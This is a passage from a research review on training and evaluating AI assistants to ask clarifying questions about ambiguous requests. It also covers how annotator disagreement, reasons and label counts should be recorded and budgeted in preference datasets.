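In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) account for the user's limited patience in training. They start with detailed descriptions of images. A model splits each description into separate details and rates their importance. They then hide some details at random, with important ones more likely to be hidden, and another model writes a natural request from the rest.

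The assistant questions a simulated user who answers only what it asks, then writes its best description of the image. The reward is the weighted share of the hidden details that this description contains. If the hidden details have weights of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, asking about the first alone earns 0.9 / 1.5 = 60% of the full reward. Because the user may stop answering at any point, this reward teaches the assistant to ask the most important question first.

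Unlike the two other training studies, this one included real users. In 456 sessions, 76 people tried to reproduce a reference image with an assistant's help. The trained assistant led to closer matches with fewer questions, in less time and at lower cost. So better questions can reduce the burden on users, at least for this task. But the assistant was trained only on requests with something missing, not on complete ones.

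### Several answers at once, or a stated assumption

*AMBISTEER* (Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026) studied ambiguous questions about images, such as "What is the man holding?" when the picture shows several men. An assistant can ask which man the user means or say what each man is holding. The researchers encouraged both responses with an instruction and with activation steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to a model's internal activations while it writes.

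On one dataset, one model asked for clarification on about 44% of the ambiguous questions with the instruction alone and 92% with both methods. However, models also began to ask for clarification on clear questions, or to list several answers to them. Across three models, the combination handled 59% of all inputs properly. Adding a classifier to predict whether each question was ambiguous, and reversing the steering for questions it predicted were clear, raised this to 77%. Listing several answers has the same problem as asking, because the assistant has to identify ambiguous questions or it will give needlessly long answers to clear ones.

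The assistant can also choose one reading and say so, for example by opening a terminal and mentioning that it can describe the server in character instead. Users who wanted a terminal lose almost nothing, and the others know at once what to correct. The studies described here did not measure how well this works. The results of Hu and colleagues suggest a limit, because a model can't state an assumption it hasn't identified. Their models had to write down the assumption behind each open decision before asking about it, and they still overlooked many of the decisions that caused errors.

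### Who decided that a request was ambiguous?

The benchmarks and methods differ in what makes a request count as incomplete, but none of them keeps graded human disagreement.

| Work | What counts as a gap | Who or what decided | Graded human disagreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiL-Bench, Trinh and colleagues | A removed, blurred or contradictory detail | Trained annotators, checked by reviewers | No |
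| AM-Bench, Huang and colleagues | A blurred or removed detail | A model's draft, checked by the researchers | No |
| Timing study, Gulati and colleagues | A removed detail | An earlier benchmark | No, but it grades the effect on agents |
| Data queries, Hu and colleagues | A choice that the input doesn't state | One reference program | No |
| CIGAsk, Li and colleagues | The label "ambiguous" | Annotators of the source datasets | No |
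| CLEAT, Huang and colleagues | No label, only a better result after asking | A simulated user's goal and a score | No, but it grades the gain |
| Image requests, Pranav M R and colleagues | A removed detail | A random draw, weighted by a model | No, but it grades importance |
| AmbiSteer, Riedler and colleagues | The label "ambiguous" | Human annotations, reduced to yes or no | No |

Removing a detail from a task does not guarantee that people would disagree about how to fill the gap. HiL-Bench therefore excludes details that an experienced developer could guess, such as a common default setting, and requires that nothing in the task favours one reading over another. This makes the scoring fair but leaves out difficult cases where most users mean one thing and a sizeable minority means another. An agent could get a perfect score without learning how large that minority has to be before a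 question is worthwhile.

A yes-or-no label hides the same threshold in training. With the values used earlier for the PostgreSQL example, a question is clearly worthwhile when 40% of users mean the less common reading. When only 5% do, asking carries a penalty of 0.1 but prevents an average loss of only 0.05. Both requests have two readings, so both could be labelled "ambiguous". If they are, CIGAsk's bonus favours asking by 0.6 in both cases. That outweighs the 0.05 the assistant would gain from more accurate answers, so it learns to ask in both.

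CLEAT could in principle learn the difference, because it averages results over users' goals. But its values are realistic only if the simulated users have each goal as often as real users do, and the label-free method provides no way to estimate those frequencies.

The labels also limit what researchers can measure. If two of five annotators saw a second reading but the request is labelled "clear", asking about it counts as a mistake. Some of the 26% of clear requests that CIGAsk asked about may be of this kind, but we can't tell how many from the labels. The trained model may also have missed many questions it should have asked. It asked about only 9.4% of NQ-Open queries, which Li and colleagues regard as a sign of restraint, but AmbigQA's annotators judged more than half of a subset of those queries to be ambiguous.

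For data without labels, Li and colleagues suggest estimating ambiguity from how much a model's own answers vary. This would show how ambiguous a request is, but models often answer an ambiguous request according to a single reading, so their answers vary little. Riedler and colleagues cite a 2023 study that instead identified ambiguous questions about images from differences in human annotators' answers. The study trained models to rephrase those questions rather than ask the user about them.

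## What should be recorded so that disagreement can guide clarification?

To help an assistant decide when to ask for clarification, a dataset would need four things from each annotator: their label, how they interpreted the request, a short reason for the label, and whether they would have asked the user a question before answering. Some preference datasets already contain labels and reasons, but the other two fields are a proposal. Collecting all four from many people for every request would be expensive, so a dataset's makers have to decide which requests should get several labels.

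### What each annotator would fill in

An invented record for the PostgreSQL pair shows what the extra fields add. Answer A is the role-playing reply and answer B is the terminal.

| Annotator | Better answer | Reading assumed | Reason | Would have asked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Role-play | Stays in character | No |
| 2 | A | Role-play | Friendlier | Yes |
| 3 | A | Terminal | B looks empty | No |
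| 4 | B | Terminal | Behaves like the real program | Yes |
| 5 | B | Terminal | Ready for a command | No |

Three of the five annotators thought the user wanted a terminal, but the vote was 3 to 2 for role-play. Annotator 3 expected a terminal but chose A because B seemed empty. A reward model trained on these votes would therefore learn to favour role-play, despite the majority's reading of the request. A form could also let people mark every answer they would accept, which would produce the response sets that Guerdan and colleagues recommend.

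| Field | Where it exists |
|---|---|
| Each annotator's label | MultiPref, MT-Bench, the later release of HelpSteer2 |
| Who gave the label | MultiPref, MT-Bench |
| Short reason | HelpSteer2-Preference; VariErr NLI, for sentence pairs |
| Reading assumed | Proposal; AmbiEnt lists possible readings, but of sentences |
| Whether they would have asked | Proposal |

Annotators should write down their reading before they see the two answers, because the answers may suggest one. Free text would be safer than a list of options, since Liu and colleagues' workers accepted nearly half of the distractors. The last field records only what annotators think they would ask, which may differ from what people do ask. In the drawing game that Testoni and Fernández studied, players seldom asked for a missing size.

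The record should also identify the annotator. Jha could not compare groups of annotators with HelpSteer2, because the version he examined did not identify them, or with PRISM, because no two people rated the same conversation. Knowing who gave each rating also changes the estimate of how many raters a study needs. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) calculated the ideal number of raters for comparing systems reliably. When the calculation accounted for each rater's habits across items, that number rose from 40 to 100 for a dataset of safety ratings and from 9 to 20 for one of toxicity ratings. Annotators usually work through items in batches, and a difference between two batches can look like a difference between two kinds of text. None of the datasets that *Who and What?* (2026) assessed records which batch an annotator worked on, although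 storing a batch number takes almost no effort.

### Can annotators say why they chose an answer?

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) calls it a fundamental flaw that preference data contain two answers but not what made one better. A written reason would supply this, if it is the annotator's real reason. Wang and colleagues had a language model sort the reasons in HelpSteer2-Preference. About 90% mentioned factors close to the dataset's own criteria, such as helpfulness, and only 5.9% mentioned style. Yet when Zhang and colleagues examined pairs in HelpSteer2 on which annotators disagreed, they attributed most of the disagreement to style. The two sets of categories don't match exactly, because HelpSteer2 treats length and complexity as separate criteria. But the guidelines had told annotators to focus on substance, so some may have given the reason they thought they were supposed to have.

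Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, avoid written reasons for this cause. They argue that collecting them adds a lot of work and that people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. Their method infers each annotator's rules from the labels alone:

1. A language model helps to draw up a list of things that might matter for safety, such as a mention of weapons or a reply that changes the subject.
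2. Another model marks which of these are present in each conversation.
3. For each annotator, a program finds short rules that reproduce their labels, such as "unsafe if the user asks for advice and the assistant changes the subject".
4. The researchers compare those rules with the rules that reproduce experts' labels.

They first tried the method on five language models acting as annotators. The rules, or a similar weighted list, predicted 71% to 83% of the models' held-out safety labels. They then applied it to 123 people's ratings of 350 conversations. Some annotators had misread the task and marked a conversation unsafe because of the user's message, when they were supposed to judge only the assistant's reply. Other annotators' ratings exposed a gap in the policy, which didn't specify whether changing the subject was an adequate response to a harmful message.

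A third group marked replies as unsafe when the assistant asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. Annotators may therefore vote against a question because they worry about safety, not because they think the request was clear. Developers who want to teach an assistant when to ask for clarification should separate votes based on safety from the rest.

The method would be harder to use for identifying how annotators read a request. It needs many labels from each person, and it can find only causes on its list. Annotator 3's vote for answer A would look the same as the votes of the two people who wanted role-play. Inferred rules could still help check written reasons, for instance by finding annotators who never mention length but nearly always choose the longer answer.

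### The form changes who disagrees about what

Dataset makers can have annotators rate each answer alone or choose between two. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had the same people do both. They took 720 requests with two answers each from an Anthropic dataset, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. Thirty-three computer science students rated single answers from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, compared the pairs. Two students labelled each item.

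Overall agreement was similar, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for single ratings and 0.43 for comparisons. But the students disagreed about different items in the two formats. The size of the disagreement on an item in one format had a correlation of only 0.2 with its size in the other. The lists of items with the largest disagreements in each format had an overlap of 0.25, where 1 would mean identical lists.

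Dsouza and Kovatchev go further than their data allow when they conclude that very few items are ambiguous in every format, and that difficulty depends more on the design of the task than on the item. With two annotators per item, a single careless rating can create a large disagreement, so even two rounds in the same format might have produced rather different lists of ambiguous items. The study didn't repeat any format to check this. The students were also inconsistent. Counting ties, a student's two single ratings implied the same preference as their direct comparison only 60% of the time.

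Even so, a split in one format may not appear in another. An annotator who thinks both PostgreSQL answers are good could rate each 4, but in a direct comparison would have to pick one or declare a tie. The record should therefore include the exact question and the options. Entries in a field for the assumed reading might vary less across formats, because annotators would fill it in before judging any answer, but nobody appears to have tested this.

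### Removing carelessness without removing dissent

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend preventing noise beforehand so that outlying votes don't have to be dropped later, as they were in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. They advise running a small pilot and examining each disagreement in it, giving annotators practice items, keeping sessions short, and including a control question to catch people who aren't paying attention. In their own survey, they excluded 6 of 86 participants for failing the control question, not for holding unusual opinions.

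They also warn against instructions so detailed that they replace people's judgement. In one of their examples, researchers studying television violence pushed so hard for agreement that their categories put *America's Funniest Home Videos* on the same level as a crime series. The coders agreed, but the result was of little use for describing what viewers think. For ambiguous requests, the instructions can be strict about procedure, such as reading both answers to the end, and still let annotators decide what the request means.

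### How many labels does one request need?

Three or five labels give little information about how annotators would split on a single request. If 60% of all possible annotators favour answer A and 40% favour B, three labels will be unanimous 28% of the time, and B will win the majority 35% of the time. Three labels cannot split 60 to 40, and the closest they can get is 2 to 1. Five labels can, but they split 3 to 2 for A only 35% of the time.

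A model that learns from many requests can average out some of this error. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much, using 3,113 ChaosNLI items with 100 labels each. The study trained a small model on soft labels made from random subsets of those labels. It then tested how closely the model's probabilities on new items matched the share of people who chose each label (KL divergence), and how well the model's uncertainty tracked which items divided people (the correlation between model and human entropy). The last two columns show how much of the possible improvement was achieved with each number of labels, where 0% is a model trained on majority labels and 100% is one trained on all 100 labels.

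| Labels per item | Typical error in a 60% share | Matching the human shares | Tracking which items divide people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28 points | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 22 points | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 15 points | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 11 points | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 7 points | 98% | 98% |
| 100 | 5 points | 100% | 100% |

Ten labels per item are nearly enough to match the share of annotators choosing each label, but tracking which items divide annotators takes 20 to 50. Kohli explains that KL divergence depends mostly on the share of the most popular label, which a few votes estimate fairly well, while entropy also depends on the sizes of the minorities. An assistant deciding when to ask for clarification needs to track which items divide people, so the usual three to five labels are least adequate for this purpose.

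Label smoothing is not a substitute for real soft labels. It makes a model less certain by moving the same amount of probability away from the majority label on every item, so it can't teach the model which items are ambiguous. It brought the model closer to the human shares, but the model's uncertainty tracked the divided items no better than before, with a correlation of 0.45 to 0.49 compared with 0.64 for real soft labels.

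These thresholds come from sentence pairs with three possible labels. A test on safety ratings showed the same pattern, but requests to an assistant vary much more and may need different thresholds.

### More labels or more requests?

Kohli kept the set of items fixed, so the study doesn't show whether 1,000 labels are better spread over 100 requests or 1,000. The better choice depends on what the labels are for.

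Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, prove that one label per item is best for finding out which of two classifiers is more accurate, provided the budget is large enough. The classifiers could be two model judges that mark answers as acceptable or not. A simplified version of the argument compares one label on each of 3n items with three labels on each of n items:

- If each label is correct with probability q, taking the majority of three multiplies the better classifier's average lead on the test by 1 + 2q(1 − q). This is 1.32 when q is 0.8, and it can never be more than 1.5.
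- Testing on three times as many items makes the same lead easier to distinguish from chance by a factor of √3, or about 1.73.

The extra items therefore help more than the cleaner labels, except in some cases the researchers list, such as when unlabelled items are expensive. More importantly for ambiguous requests, the proof assumes that each item has one correct label and that annotators who choose another are wrong.

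Lin, Mausam and Weld found that classifiers are often more accurate when trained on single labels for more items, but that relabelling can be worthwhile depending on the type of classifier, the accuracy of the workers and the budget. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) studies how to predict a whole panel's votes after seeing a few of them, a goal closer to measuring disagreement. On three datasets of emotion labels, the second additional vote on an item improved predictions only about a third as much as the first. In all 15 comparisons, spreading a fixed budget over more items beat concentrating it on fewer, and the difference was statistically significant in 14.

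One compromise is to collect a few labels on every request and add more where they disagree. Suppose 200 of 1,000 requests would split all possible annotators 60 to 40, and the other 800 would split them 90 to 10. With three labels per request, about 144 of the 200 and 216 of the 800 would get a split vote. Adding seven labels to each of those 360 brings the total to 5,520, compared with 10,000 for ten labels on every request. The new labels would show fairly well which of the 360 are really contested.

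This approach misses the 56 contested requests on which the first three annotators happened to agree. The first three labels also overstate disagreement on the chosen requests, because those requests were chosen for having a split. On the 216 clearer requests, the minority share among those labels is always a third, when the true figure is a tenth. Only the seven new labels should therefore count towards the soft label.

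### Letting models choose what people review

Models can do the first round of labelling much more cheaply. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, 5,000 human labels cost $416 (about 8 cents each), while GPT-5.2 labelled nearly 26,000 comments for $28 (about a tenth of a cent each). The difficulty is choosing which items people should still see. *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda and colleagues, 2024), the source of MultiPref, studies how to learn which preference pairs to send to people and which to a model.

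Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, choose the pairs with a reward model:

1. A language model labels every pair.
2. A reward model learns from those labels and scores the answers.
3. Where the scores strongly support the language model's label, the label stays. Where they strongly contradict it, the program reverses it without consulting anyone.
4. People label pairs from the region in between, starting where the scores still lean against the language model's label.
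5. The reward model trains again on the improved labels, and the cycle repeats.

On two public datasets, this matched the accuracy of full human labelling with 6% to 7% of the human work. But accuracy here means agreement with one human choice per pair, so the method is designed to find the model's mistakes, not the pairs people disagree on. These can be very different pairs. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the score gaps of ordinary reward models were no better than chance at finding pairs that divided people. When a person reviews a divided pair, their single label replaces the model's, and the disagreement goes unrecorded.

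A model's stated confidence is also an unreliable guide. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) tested whether people could skip the items on which a low-cost model was at least 90% confident. On a task about empathy, the model was that confident on 78% of the items but was right on only 38% of them.

Disagreement among several models is a more promising signal, since it tends to be higher on texts that divide people. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* recommends that people first label a small random sample to find gaps in the instructions, and then review the texts on which models disagree. It also recommends leaving out models that agree with people much less than people agree with each other, because a weak model's disagreement may only show that it can't follow the instructions. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026),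 a method for historical documents, shows reviewers the two conflicting outputs so that they don't just accept a single suggestion. If a request is ambiguous, the two outputs might also show its two readings, but reviewers should write down their own reading first.

For preference pairs, the signal may be much weaker. When Dsouza and Kovatchev compared pairs of small models on their 720 items, the models' disagreement correlated with the students' at only about 0.1. The largest of those models had 8 billion parameters, so stronger models might do better.

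### Requests on which all the models agree

If people review only the items on which models disagree, nobody checks the items on which every model makes the same mistake. Kraus and Kroll's case study shows how many items this can leave out. To choose between two filters for controversial questions, they ran both on 7,795 questions from PRISM, which they had picked because it contains many such questions. They then had 80 people judge 50 of the 988 questions that only the stricter filter had flagged. Most answers supported the stricter filter. But the survey included none of the 6,720 questions that both filters had let through, so it couldn't show how many controversial questions both had missed.

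Larger panels reduce the problem but don't solve it. All 32 of Li and colleagues' judges missed the human majority label on 3.8% of one set of sentence pairs, 0.8% of another and 0.4% of the items about which explanation is more likely, compared with 5.1% for Kohli's nine judges. Some of these items would still reach a reviewer, because with three possible labels the judges can disagree even when all of them are wrong. Better models may help less than expected, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar errors. Shared errors seem especially likely on ambiguous requests, because models often settle on the same reading.

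Xu and colleagues have people check a sample of the pairs that their reward model considers easy, but it is less than 0.1% of the data and serves only to detect a serious mismatch with the user's preferences. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* uses a random sample more fully. People judge whether each sampled text is ambiguous, whatever the models did, and the result corrects the models' figure for the whole collection:

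estimated share of ambiguous texts = share on which models disagree + (ambiguous texts the models agreed on − clear texts they disagreed on) / size of the sample

In a hypothetical collection of 10,000 requests, models disagree on 15%. People review a random 500 and find 60 ambiguous requests on which the models agreed and 25 clear ones on which the models disagreed. The correction is (60 − 25) / 500, or 7 percentage points, which raises the estimated share of ambiguous requests from 15% to 22%, with a margin of error of about 4 points.

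The random sample corrects the count of ambiguous requests but can't identify the ones outside the sample. The models agreed on about 8,500 requests. At the rate found in the sample, roughly 1,200 of those would be ambiguous, and people would have seen only 60 of them. To find more, a developer could look for features those 60 share, such as opening with "pretend you are", and send similar requests to several annotators.
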